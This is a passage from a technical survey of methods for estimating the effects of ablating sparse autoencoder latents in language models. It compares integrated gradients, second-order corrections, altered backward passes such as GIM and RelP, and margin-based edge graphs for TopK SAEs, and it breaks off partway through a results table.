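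Completeness provides a test of whether $N$ is large enough, and the test takes little compute. The researcher replaces all the latents at a site in one run and compares the resulting change with the sum of the estimates. A large gap means the path needs more points or better placed ones. The individual scores can still be wrong when the gap is small, because their errors can cancel in the sum.

### Interpolating the prompt instead of the latents

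Repeating the path for every layer takes a lot of compute in a deep model. Hanna and colleagues avoid this by running the model on several mixtures of two prompts' embeddings, the vectors that the model first converts tokens into. One backward pass per mixture gives gradients at every layer, so five mixtures take five forward and five backward passes however deep the model is.

They call the method edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, because they score the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani give the version for single components. For a residual-stream latent, the same approach gives

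$$\hat{T}_i^{\,\text{input}} = (r_i - f_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\nabla_x m(e_k)\cdot v_i,$$

where $e_k$ is the $k$-th mixture of embeddings. The change in the latent comes from the two real prompts, and only the gradient comes from the mixtures.

The mixtures do not move the latent evenly from $f_i$ to $r_i$, because the layers below it are nonlinear. Suppose an embedding value $e$ falls from 1 to 0, the latent's activation is $e^2$, and the metric is the square of the activation. The true effect of setting the latent to zero is $-1$, and a path that moves the latent itself evenly gives this value. Along the input path, the slope $2e^2$ averages two thirds, so the estimate is about $-0.67$ even with many points. Completeness holds for the embeddings but not for latents at later layers.

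*Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that the input path also needs a second prompt that matches the first token by token. The path therefore can't be used for zero ablation on a single text. A researcher could instead scale the embeddings down to zero, which Sundararajan and colleagues suggest as a baseline for text, but the latents at later layers might not reach zero at the end of that path.

Averaging gradients along any path allows a wider choice of metrics, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those on the original prompt. This divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt, so its gradient there is zero and the one-pass estimate is zero for every latent. Elsewhere along the path, the gradient is generally nonzero. An integration rule that includes the original end still uses one of its points where the gradient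 is zero.

### Evidence on accuracy and on the two kinds of path

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. They compared its scores with those from exact patching and from ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP), the one-pass estimate for edges. They also measured the faithfulness of the resulting circuits, which is the share of the model's performance that remains when activations from a contrasting prompt replace those outside the circuit.

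Averaging the gradients improved the circuits much more clearly than it improved the estimates. In a task that asks for the country of a given capital, EAP-IG circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness than EAP circuits at every size. For subject–verb agreement, EAP circuits had no faithfulness until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block. But EAP-IG did not consistently predict the effect of patching an edge more accurately than EAP, and the difference between the two methods was small compared with their errors.

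The ranking results were also mixed. The correlation between EAP-IG scores and exact effects exceeded 0.8 on every task and was always higher than for EAP. But the rank correlation over all edges was lower, and EAP-IG's top edges generally matched the exact top edges better than EAP's did only in lists of up to about 50. The method thus seems to help mainly with the strongest edges, which matter most in a small circuit. Its failure to predict single patches is unsurprising, since every edge changes along the input path.

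In their tests, the slower method that moves activations layer by layer did about as well as the input path. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) compares the two in 11 combinations of model and task, scoring how well the resulting circuits perform. The input path scored higher in nine, lower in one and the same in one. This favours the input path for finding circuits, but the score doesn't measure how close an estimate is to the effect of an ablation. Both comparisons tested larger components, not SAE latents.

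### How many points, and whether they need to be realistic

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 points to approximate the integral within 5%. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 on three tasks, found that circuits were about equally faithful with any number above 2, and chose 5. They suggest that finding circuits may not need an accurate integral, and that two similar prompts lie close together, whereas work on images often starts from a black image, which is far from any photograph. The second explanation applies less well to zero ablation, where all the latents at a site are scaled down to zero together.

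They also tested a method with no intermediate points, which averages the gradients on the two prompts and multiplies by the change in activation. EAP-IG with five points beat it on only one of the six tasks. For the tanh latent, averaging the slopes at 3 and 0 gives $-1.51$, about 1.5 times the true effect. The method is still attractive for ranking because it takes two backward passes for the whole model and every gradient comes from a prompt that the model could really receive.

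Points partway along the path are less natural than its ends. Half of one word's embedding plus half of another's corresponds to no text, and a JumpReLU latent never takes a value between zero and its threshold in ordinary use. For a path that moves one latent, this cannot bias the result, because the integral depends only on the metric at the two ends. Strange behaviour in between only makes the curve rougher, so integrating it takes more points. For a path that moves several latents together, the ends fix only the sum of the scores, and each latent's score depends on the path. If the metric is $f_1 f_2$ and starts at 1, ablating $f_1$ and then $f_2$ gives scores of $-1$ and 0, whereas the straight path gives $-0.5$ each. Behaviour at unrealistic points can therefore shift credit between latents. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that combinations unlike anything in training could produce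 such artifacts, but did not test it. Averaging the gradients on two real prompts gives good results, which suggests that the intermediate points often add little but does not show whether they do harm.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found another problem with the straight path. For an edge in GPT-2 Small, gradients were near zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so those parts added almost nothing to the score. Their method, EAP-GP, starts at the original activation and repeatedly moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the replaced activation. It then averages the gradients at the points along the way and multiplies by the total change.

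Flat stretches waste evaluation points but don't make the integral wrong, because the metric is constant there and the average has to include that. Suppose a path for the tanh latent jumped from 3 to 1.5 and took all its slopes between 1.5 and 0. The average slope would be 0.60, and multiplying it by the full change of $-3$ would give $-1.81$, nearly twice the true effect. A correct path integral multiplies each slope by the step taken at that point. EAP-GP multiplies every slope by the total change, which is right for evenly spaced points on a straight line but not for an adaptive path, so its scores need not sum to the joint effect. Its update rule also doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the replaced activation.

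The method can still be useful for ranking. On a task of choosing between two names, GPT-2 Small circuits with 2.5% of the edges reached 80.1% faithfulness with EAP-GP, 62.4% with EAP-IG and 56.9% with EAP. The figures were closer on a task of completing a range of years, at 99.8%, 97.6% and 96.3% respectively. EAP-GP took nearly five times as long as EAP-IG. Zhang and colleagues found that four or five steps were enough and that more steps sometimes reduced faithfulness, which they attribute partly to unstable gradients near the end of the path.

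## Correcting the estimate with second derivatives or altered backward passes

Integrated gradients improve on the one-pass estimate by measuring the gradient at more points. Another option is to compute the second derivative at the original activation, which gives the first Taylor term that the estimate drops. Other methods still use a single backward pass but get different gradients from it by changing how it treats softmax, normalization and activation functions.

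### The second-order correction

Let $\delta = (r_i - f_i)\,v_i$ be the change that ablating latent $i$ makes to the activation vector $x$. To second order,

$$m(x + \delta) - m(x) \approx \nabla_x m \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which give the rate at which each slope changes as each entry of $x$ increases. The first term is the one-pass estimate and the second is the correction. For the curve $3f - f^2$ at an activation of 2, the estimate for zero ablation is $+2$ and the correction is $-4$. Their sum, $-2$, is the true effect because this curve has no terms above second order.

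At one position in Gemma-2-2B, $H$ has 2,304 rows and columns, or 5.3 million entries. A Hessian-vector product gives $H\delta$ without computing $H$ itself. The first backward pass computes the gradient, and the program records the operations used. It then takes the dot product of the gradient with $\delta$ and runs a second backward pass from that single number. Since $\delta$ is held constant, the result is $H\delta$, and taking its dot product with $\delta$ gives $\delta^\top H\delta$. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass.

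They also use the correction as a warning. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla_x m \cdot \delta|}.$$

A score near 0 means the slope hardly changes at first, and a score near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate.

### Large changes and sub-steps

The corrected estimate still omits the cubic and higher terms. If the second derivative changes at a rate of at most $L$ along the path, the remaining error is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$. Zhang and Wang reduce this bound by dividing the change $\delta$ into $K$ equal sub-steps and computing a new gradient and correction at the start of each. Each sub-step's bound is $K^3$ times smaller, so the $K$ bounds add up to $1/K^2$ of the original.

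| Metric and change | One-pass estimate | One correction | Five sub-steps | True effect | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\tanh(f)$, from 3 to 0 | −0.030 | −0.118 | −0.977 | −0.995 | 3.0 |
| $\tanh(f)$, from 1 to 4 | +1.260 | −1.619 | +0.194 | +0.238 | 2.3 |
| $\text{ReLU}(f-2)$, from 3 to 0 | −3 | −3 | −1.2 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, one correction recovers little of the missing effect because the curve is nearly flat at 3 and its second derivative is also small. The score of 3 flags the latent, but the error is 33 times the estimate. In the second row, a contrasting prompt raises the activation, and the correction overshoots so far that the corrected estimate has the wrong sign. The curve in the third row has a corner, which violates the assumption that the curve is smooth. The second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so the score does not flag the estimate,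 even though it is three times too large.

Five corrected sub-steps take ten backward passes. Integrated gradients with ten midpoints takes the same number and gives $-0.995$ for the first row. On a smooth curve, with equal numbers of backward passes, the error of corrected sub-steps is, to leading order, sixteen times that of midpoint gradients. Integrated gradients with well-chosen points is therefore hard to improve on for a single latent.

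### Sharing the correction among latents

The first-order estimate uses the same gradient for every latent, and only the final dot product differs. The second-order correction also uses the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$, which depends on the latent, so each latent needs its own second backward pass. That pass takes more compute than the single forward pass that would give the latent's exact effect, so the correction saves compute only if many latents can share it.

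Zhang and Wang describe such sharing. They compute one product for all the components' changes together, then read off each component's part. For latents at one site, the correction for latent $i$ becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H \sum_j \delta_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^\top H \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^\top H \delta_j.$$

The last sum contains the interactions with other latents, which are not part of the effect of a single ablation. If the metric is $f_1 f_2$ and both activations are 1, the one-pass estimate of $-1$ for each latent is exact, but the shared correction changes it to $-0.5$, the same score that integrated gradients give on a joint path.

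The paper doesn't make clear which version produced its results. Its error guarantee applies to separate corrections, but its explanation of why the method scales relies on sharing them. It counts ten backward passes per attention head for both five sub-steps and ten-point integrated gradients, yet it reports results for the first on Llama-3.1-8B and calls the second infeasible on that model.

Random signs can remove most of the interactions. If the program flips the sign of each $\delta_j$ at random before the shared product and flips it back when reading off the result, the interaction terms average to zero over repeated draws and the wanted term is unchanged. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compares its method, which learns corrections from exact ablations, with such randomized probes.

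The reliability score doesn't save computation either, because calculating it requires the correction. Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the high-scoring components in GPT-2 keeps 97% of the gain with 28% of the computation, but identifying those components requires computing the correction for all of them. The score is more useful for choosing which components to evaluate with several sub-steps or an exact ablation.

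A cut-off of 0.3 is an imperfect guide to which estimates have large errors. On heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, it caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and about a third of the flagged components had errors that large.

### Results on heads and neurons

Zhang and Wang tested five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, almost entirely on attention heads, neurons, MLP outputs and whole residual-stream vectors. Their main measure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. The table shows results for seven of their fourteen combinations of model and task. In the name task the model chooses between two names, and in the factual task it completes a statement of fact. GIM, in the last column, is one of the altered backward passes.

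| Model and task | One-pass | One correction | Five sub-steps | Integrated gradients, ten points | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 25.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run | 30.6 |
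| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run | 71.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | not run | 89.5 |

A single correction lowered the error in thirteen of the fourteen combinations. It more than doubled the error for the name task on Pythia-410M, as in the tanh example where the correction overshoots. With five sub-steps, the error for Llama-3.1-8B fell by 82% on the name task, the largest improvement Zhang and Wang report for that model, but by only 8% on facts.

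Curvature does not easily explain the remaining errors. Zhang and Wang move one head at a time for integrated gradients, so with enough points the result should converge to the exact effect. On the Pythia name task, however, the error was 17.3% with ten points and 18.5% with 35. On the factual tasks, sub-steps and integrated gradients level off at nearly the same large error. The scores and the exact patches may correspond to slightly different interventions, in which case better derivatives could not eliminate the error.

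With equal compute, five sub-steps and ten-point integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks. Sub-steps did better on the other two, by 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. Zhang and Wang also describe sub-steps as more accurate at 3.5 times less compute on the Pythia name task, but that comparison is with 35-point integrated gradients, which did worse than the ten-point version.

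Median errors over all heads are much smaller. One correction reduced them from 4–7% to about 1% in four models. When Zhang and Wang set heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B, the correction reduced the median error from 18–19% to about 4%. For whole residual-stream vectors, it reduced the median error from 42–45% to 14% in the two models tested.

In GPT-2, the curvature changes fastest at early layers, with the typical rate falling from 0.065 at the first layer to 0.0001 at the last. This fits the larger errors that Marks and colleagues saw at early layers of Pythia-70M. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate shows no such trend with depth.

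### Is the curvature in the neuron or in the network?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises downstream of the patched unit, since a neuron's own curvature barely correlated with the network's. This comparison is weaker than it looks. If a neuron has input $z$ and output $a = \phi(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = \phi''(z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \phi'(z)^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a^2}.$$

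The first term is the neuron's own contribution to the curvature, and it includes the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. The local correction printed in the paper, $\tfrac{1}{2}\phi''(z)\delta^2$, omits this slope. The slope varies between neurons, so a low correlation and a poor correction would be likely even if all the curvature came from the activation function.

Other results in the same paper suggest that the activation function greatly affects the estimate's accuracy. Replacing a neuron's input with its value on another prompt has the same true effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value. The estimates differ because only the one for the input requires a linear approximation of the activation function. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35% for inputs and 6% for outputs.

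As with a neuron's output, all of the error for a residual-stream latent comes from later layers. The error for neuron outputs is small, which suggests that the error from later layers is often modest. The second-order correction also helped least for neuron outputs, reducing the median error by 2% in Pythia-2.8B and 7% in Pythia-410M.

### The one test on SAE latents

The paper's main text leaves sparse autoencoders to future work, but an appendix reports tests of the correction on about 2,500 latents at each of two residual-stream layers of GPT-2 Small, using the name task. The correction lowered the mean absolute error by 81% at layer 5 and 86% at layer 9.

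The one-pass estimates had little error to remove, since their correlations with the true effects were already 0.9999 and 0.9996 and their mean error at layer 9 was 0.0007. This shows that the correction works for latents when the estimate is already good. Gemma is the harder case. Guo and colleagues found correlations of about 0.6 there, and no experiment has tested the correction on Gemma's latents.

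### GIM: gradients for joint changes

Methods that alter the backward pass change the gradient but not the model's output. They still estimate each latent's effect by multiplying the new gradient by the latent's decoder direction and its change in activation, so one backward pass is enough for all latents.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), the method in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, makes three changes. The first addresses saturated attention. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights with a temperature of 2, that is, it halves the scores before the softmax. This flattens the weights and makes small slopes larger.

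Suppose three positions have attention weights of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. The first two carry the same information and have a value of 1, and the third has a value of 0. The slope of the head's output with respect to the first score is $0.495 \times 0.01$, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the same formula gives 0.031.

| Change in the head's output | One score falls by 6 | Both scores fall by 6 |
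|---|---|---|
| True change | −0.01 | −0.79 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| Temperature of 2 | −0.19 | −0.37 |

GIM's altered gradient is closer to the effect of lowering both scores but further from the effect of lowering one. GIM is designed this way so that a head gets credit even when another position can stand in for the one it loses. Whether this suits a latent depends on which scores its ablation lowers. Ablating a latent that shapes the query may lower both scores, while ablating one at an attended position may lower only that position's score. GIM always assumes that the interacting scores change together, but for latents at early layers it's hard to tell in advance which scores will change.

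The second change treats the normalization scale as a constant. For a latent that is a small part of the activation vector, the change replaces one small error with another of opposite sign, as in the earlier example.

The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, such as queries and keys. When a latent supplies both factors entirely, as in the earlier example of $f^2$, halving corrects the doubled estimate exactly. But a single latent usually supplies only a small part of each. If it contributes 0.1 to each of two factors equal to 1, ablating it changes the product by $-0.19$. The ordinary estimate is $-0.20$, and the halved one is $-0.10$. Halving also affects the ranking, because it shrinks effects that pass through several products more than effects that reach the output directly.

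GIM does well at finding circuits, its intended task. Its circuits scored 2.13 on average on the MIB benchmark, compared with 1.56 for integrated gradients along the input path and 0.93 for the one-pass estimate. This score averages faithfulness over circuit sizes. It can exceed 1 because a circuit that omits parts working against the answer can outperform the full model. On MIB's other score, which measures how closely circuits match the full model, GIM was about as good as integrated gradients.

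In Zhang and Wang's comparison on the five most influential heads, GIM did worse than the ordinary gradient at estimating individual effects on twelve of thirteen tasks. In a smaller comparison that covered heads generally, on Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM may therefore improve typical estimates but worsen those for the most influential heads.

### RelP: lines through the origin

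Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs. RelP too freezes the normalization scale and halves the gradient in gated MLP blocks, which multiply two signals. It adds a rule for activation functions. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by a factor that depends on $z$, and RelP treats that factor as a constant. This replaces the slope of the curve at $z$ with the slope of the line from the origin to that point.

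For the tanh latent at 3, the line from the origin has a slope of $0.995/3 = 0.332$. Multiplying this slope by the change of $-3$ gives the exact effect, $-0.995$, with a single backward pass. The rule is exact here because the ablation takes the function's entire input to zero. If two latents contribute 1.5 each, the slope is the same and each latent gets $-0.498$, the same inflated share that integrated gradients gives on the joint path.

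The rule also can't account for a neuron switching on. For the earlier GELU neuron, whose output rises by 0.89 when the latent is set to zero, RelP gives $+0.07$. This has the right sign, unlike the ordinary estimate, but is thirteen times too small.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs from the name task, using whole component outputs as units. These are some of the correlations with the true effects:

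| Model | MLP outputs, one-pass → RelP | Residual stream, one-pass → RelP | Attention outputs, one-pass → RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

RelP did better than the ordinary gradient in every case except the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small. The gains may not carry over to latents, because patching a whole vector is a much larger change than ablating one latent, and the ordinary gradient is least accurate for large changes. Correlation is also unaffected by a common scale factor, so estimates that were all half the right size would still score perfectly.

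The two versions of RelP differ in how they treat attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let the gradient pass through the attention weights as usual, while *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) holds the weights constant. The second version gives a score of zero to a latent that only helps a head attend to the right position, however much ablating it would change the answer.

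Both groups tried RelP on SAE latents, but they measured the faithfulness of circuits, not the effects of single ablations. For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues found a slight improvement for SAEs on MLP outputs and none for SAEs on the residual stream. RelP needs one backward pass instead of ten, so it is more efficient for proposing a circuit. Estimating the size of a single latent's effect still requires the ordinary gradient or an exact ablation.

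## Estimating the effect of one latent on another

A list of influential latents doesn't show how they affect one another. In the subject–verb circuits that Marks and colleagues found, latents that detect a plural subject feed later latents that promote plural verbs. To draw this connection as an edge in a graph, a researcher needs to know how much ablating the upstream latent changes the downstream latent's activation, and how much that change affects the output.

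### The edge formula

Write $u$ for the upstream latent and $d$ for the downstream latent. Marks and colleagues estimate the effect that passes from $u$ through $d$ to the metric as

$$\hat{T}_{u \to d} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_d}\;\frac{\partial f_d}{\partial f_u}\;(r_u - f_u).$$

The last two factors predict how much $d$ changes when $u$ moves to its reference value, and the first factor converts that change into a change in the metric. Suppose zero ablation lowers $u$ by 4, $d$ rises by 0.5 per unit of $u$, and the metric rises by 0.2 per unit of $d$. The formula predicts that $d$ falls by 2 and the metric by 0.4. Measuring this effect exactly takes two runs. The researcher ablates $u$ in the first and records the new value of $d$, then overwrites only $d$ with that value in the second.

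The formula works as it stands when nothing else in the graph lies between the two latents. Marks and colleagues place SAEs on the residual stream and on the outputs of attention and MLP blocks. A residual-stream latent can therefore reach a residual-stream latent one layer later directly, or through attention and MLP latents on the way. The graph already has edges for the indirect routes, so the direct edge should leave them out:

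$$\hat{T}_{u \to d} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_d}\left(\frac{\partial f_d}{\partial f_u} - \sum_k \frac{\partial f_d}{\partial f_k}\,\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial f_u}\right)(r_u - f_u),$$

where $k$ runs over the nodes in between.

In the example, suppose an MLP latent $k$ changes by 0.6 per unit of $u$, and $d$ changes by 0.5 per unit of $k$. This route accounts for $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$ of the total slope of 0.5, which leaves 0.2 for the direct edge. The direct edge has an estimated effect of $-0.16$, and the route through $k$ accounts for the other $-0.24$. Without the subtraction, that $-0.24$ would appear twice in the graph.

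If the sum covers every intermediate latent and SAE error term, only the direct path through the residual stream between the two layers remains. If $d$ is active, the bracket then reduces to the dot product of $u$'s decoder direction and $d$'s encoder direction.

One backward pass from $d$ gives its slopes with respect to all upstream latents, so the number of passes grows with the number of downstream latents in the graph. Each error term is a vector, with 512 entries in Pythia-70M, and a naive calculation would run one backward pass per entry. Marks and colleagues instead take the dot product of the error vector and the metric's gradient with respect to it, holding that gradient constant. This gives a single number, so one further backward pass is enough.

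### Why the selection rule now matters

The estimate for a latent's effect on the output doesn't involve any encoder. An edge does, because the downstream latent's activation comes out of an encoder that reads the altered activation vector. This encoder first computes a score for each latent, $p_d = e_d \cdot x' + c_d$, where $x'$ is the downstream activation vector, $e_d$ is the encoder direction and $c_d$ is a constant. The selection rule then acts on these scores. If $J$ is the matrix of slopes from the upstream vector to the downstream one, then

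$$\frac{\partial f_d}{\partial f_u} = \begin{cases} e_d \cdot J v_u & \text{if } d \text{ is active,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest positive scores as activations and sets the rest to zero. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) points out that at most $k^2$ of these slopes are therefore nonzero between two TopK SAEs. With $k = 16$ and 32,768 latents in each SAE, at most 256 of about a billion pairs of latents have a nonzero slope.

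The zeros are correct as slopes, since an infinitesimal change doesn't activate an inactive latent. But an ablation can push an inactive latent past the cutoff, and the size of the error then depends on the selection rule. Under ReLU, a latent whose score rises from $-0.1$ to 0.1 gets an activation of 0.1, so the estimate misses only a small change. Under JumpReLU with a threshold of 2, a latent whose score rises from 1.9 to 2.1 jumps from 0 to 2.1. TopK produces the same kind of jump, but because it keeps only a fixed number of latents, a latent can also become active when another's score falls.

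Take five downstream latents and $k = 2$, and suppose that ablating an upstream latent changes their scores as follows.

| Latent | Score before | Score after | Activation before | Activation after | Predicted without reselecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| C | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

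No score changes by more than 0.3, but B's activation falls from 2.0 to zero and C's rises from zero to 2.1. The last column gives the first-order prediction, which adds the score changes to the activations of the latents that were already active. The prediction is correct for A, but it puts B's fall at only 10% and leaves C at zero. The error vector is 95% as long as the true change, so the prediction is barely better than assuming no change. All the slopes are exact in this example, so the error comes entirely from keeping the old selection of active latents.

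### How often ablations change the selection

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Karl Li measured how common such swaps are. He used five public pairs of TopK SAEs, each with one SAE at a layer and another at the next layer. Four pairs were for versions of Pythia-70M and one was for Pythia-160M. At 512 positions in ordinary text, he set each active upstream latent to zero in turn and exactly recomputed the next layer at that position.

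Between 74 and 89% of these ablations changed which latents the downstream SAE selected, because many scores lie close to the cutoff. The best unselected latent typically fell short by only 0.008 to 0.018, in the units of the residual stream. When Li reduced the upstream latent by 10% instead of removing it, the selection changed in only 19 to 25% of cases.

When an ablation did change which latents were selected, the latents that entered or left the selection accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in the downstream activations. The activations of these latents changed by a median of 6 to 10 times as much as their scores.

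Li also tested one pair of ReLU SAEs. At least one latent crossed zero in 69% of ablations, but the latents that crossed accounted for only 5% of the squared change. This result is expected because ReLU is continuous at zero, but the ReLU SAEs were trained differently from the TopK SAEs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection rule. The ReLU SAEs' training settings match the ones that Marks and colleagues report, which suggests that selection changes did little harm to the edges in that work.

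Li defines the corresponding quantities for JumpReLU, which the Gemma Scope SAEs use, but doesn't measure them. Each JumpReLU latent has its own fixed threshold, so a drop in one latent's score can't activate another, but a latent's activation still jumps when its score crosses the threshold. How often that happens depends on how many scores lie close to their thresholds, which TopK results can't show.

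### The margin graph

Li defines a latent's margin as the signed distance between its score and the point where its selection changes. For an active TopK latent, the margin is its score minus the highest unselected score or zero, whichever is larger. For an inactive one, the margin is its score minus the lowest selected score, so it is negative. In the five-latent example, B has a margin of 0.1 and C has a margin of $-0.1$. Under ReLU the margin is the score itself, and under JumpReLU it is the score minus the threshold.

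The usual first-order prediction, which Li calls the standard graph, keeps only the slopes for active downstream latents. His margin graph keeps the predicted score change for every downstream latent, adds it to the old score, and then applies the selection rule again:

$$\hat{f}^{\text{ margin}} = \text{TopK}\big(p + (r_u - f_u)\,E J v_u\big),$$

where $E$ stacks the encoder directions. The margin graph needs no derivatives beyond those of the standard graph. In the table, it adds the changes to all five scores, picks the two largest, and gets every activation right. Li proves that this always happens when the model's computation between the two SAEs is linear along the path of the ablation, so any error that remains comes from curvature.

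He measures the error as the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true change, so a prediction of no change scores exactly 1. These are the medians for four of the pairs.

| SAE pair | Latent removed, standard → margin | Latent reduced by 10%, standard → margin |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 → 0.121 | 0.017 → 0.010 |
| Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2, TopK | 0.803 → 0.073 | 0.013 → 0.010 |
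| Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 → 0.032 | 0.007 → 0.005 |
| Pythia-70M (deduplicated), layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 → 0.022 | 0.003 → 0.002 |

For zero ablation with TopK, the standard graph's estimates are closer to no change than to the true effect. They look excellent for 10% reductions, partly because the median doesn't reflect the fifth to a quarter of cases in which TopK's selection changes.

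An estimate that lets inactive latents become active also needs to rank the latents again by their predicted scores. In a control on the layer 3 and 4 pair, Li kept every predicted score but compared it with the old cutoff. The median error, pooled over three intervention sizes, was 0.516, compared with 0.033 for the margin graph. When several scores move together, a fixed cutoff lets in too many or too few latents.

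Neither a latent's distance from the cutoff nor its predicted increase is enough on its own to predict whether it will enter the active set. Given the correct number of entering latents on the same pair, the margin graph's ranking identified 85% of them. Choosing the inactive latents nearest the cutoff identified 43%, and choosing those with the largest predicted increase identified under 3%, because most latents start too far below the cutoff to reach it.

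Better derivatives help little if the TopK selection stays frozen. On the layer 3 and 4 pair, Kramár and colleagues' softmax correction lowered the standard graph's error for zero ablation only from 0.739 to 0.731. With reselection, the same correction lowered the margin graph's error from 0.121 to 0.072. For edges between TopK latents, the selection rule therefore causes far more error than saturation of the next layer's attention does.

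The margin graph can fail by predicting a swap that doesn't happen. Suppose the predicted scores in the table stay the same, but curvature makes B fall only to 1.95 and C rise only to 1.92, so they don't swap. The margin graph's error is then about 26 times the size of the true change, while the standard graph's is only 1.3 times. This risk grows with the size of the intervention, as does the error from curvature. When Li ablated all 16 active latents of the layer 3 and 4 pair together, the margin graph had an error of 0.670 and the standard graph 0.631.

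### Integrated gradients for edges

Averaging slopes along the path reduces the error from curvature, but an edge's score also depends on which quantity's slopes the researcher averages. Fillingham and colleagues use the slopes of the downstream activations. They decode a set of upstream latents, run the model as far as the downstream SAE and encode the result. Integrated gradients then give each upstream latent a share of each downstream activation. They repeat this over samples of text and rank edges by the root mean square of their scores, which discards the sign and favours edges that are occasionally strong. An edge that scores 10 on one sample in a hundred and zero on the rest has a root mean square of 1.0 but a mean of 0.1.

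With a TopK encoder at the end of the path, these gradients leave out the jumps in activation when latents enter or leave the top k. In the five-latent example, suppose all the scores change evenly as the upstream latent falls to zero. C replaces B in the top k a quarter of the way along, when both scores are 1.95. B's score falls by 0.05 before that point and C's rises by 0.15 after it, so integrated gradients give B a change of $-0.05$ and C a change of $+0.15$. The true changes are $-2.0$ and $+2.1$. Each estimate misses the jump of 1.95 when C replaces B, where the slope is undefined, and using more points along the path doesn't recover it.

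Li avoids this by averaging the slopes of the encoder scores, which change continuously, and applying the selection rule only at the end. On the layer 3 and 4 pair, the median error for single latents, pooled over the three intervention sizes, was about 0.00003 with five points. For all 16 latents together, it was 0.124 with five points and 0.019 with ten.

Fillingham and colleagues use their scores to compare SAE designs, so missed jumps matter less to them than to someone predicting an ablation. They rank the edges, remove the weakest in stages, and measure how far the model's output probabilities move from the original. A pair of SAEs does well if a few edges are enough to keep the probabilities close to the original. Their own design, the Staircase SAE, lets each layer reuse the latents of earlier layers. Adjusted for the number of possible edges, it scored 63% better than ordinary TopK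 SAEs across the blocks of a toy transformer and 39% better on GPT-2 Small. Without this adjustment, it scored 29% worse on the toy model. Neither score measures whether an edge's estimate matches the effect of an exact ablation.

### Better latent predictions, worse output predictions

Li then tested whether the margin graph's more accurate activations also give better predictions of the model's output. Each prompt had a subject and a distracting noun that differed in number, as in "The author near the cabinets", and the metric was the logit of the correct verb minus that of the incorrect one. For each intervention on a layer 3 latent, he inserted the predicted activations at layer 4, kept the layer 4 error term from the original run, and ran the rest of the model. He compared the resulting change in the metric with the true change for 4,893 interventions whose true change was at least 0.034.

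| Layer 4 activations inserted | Mean error in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
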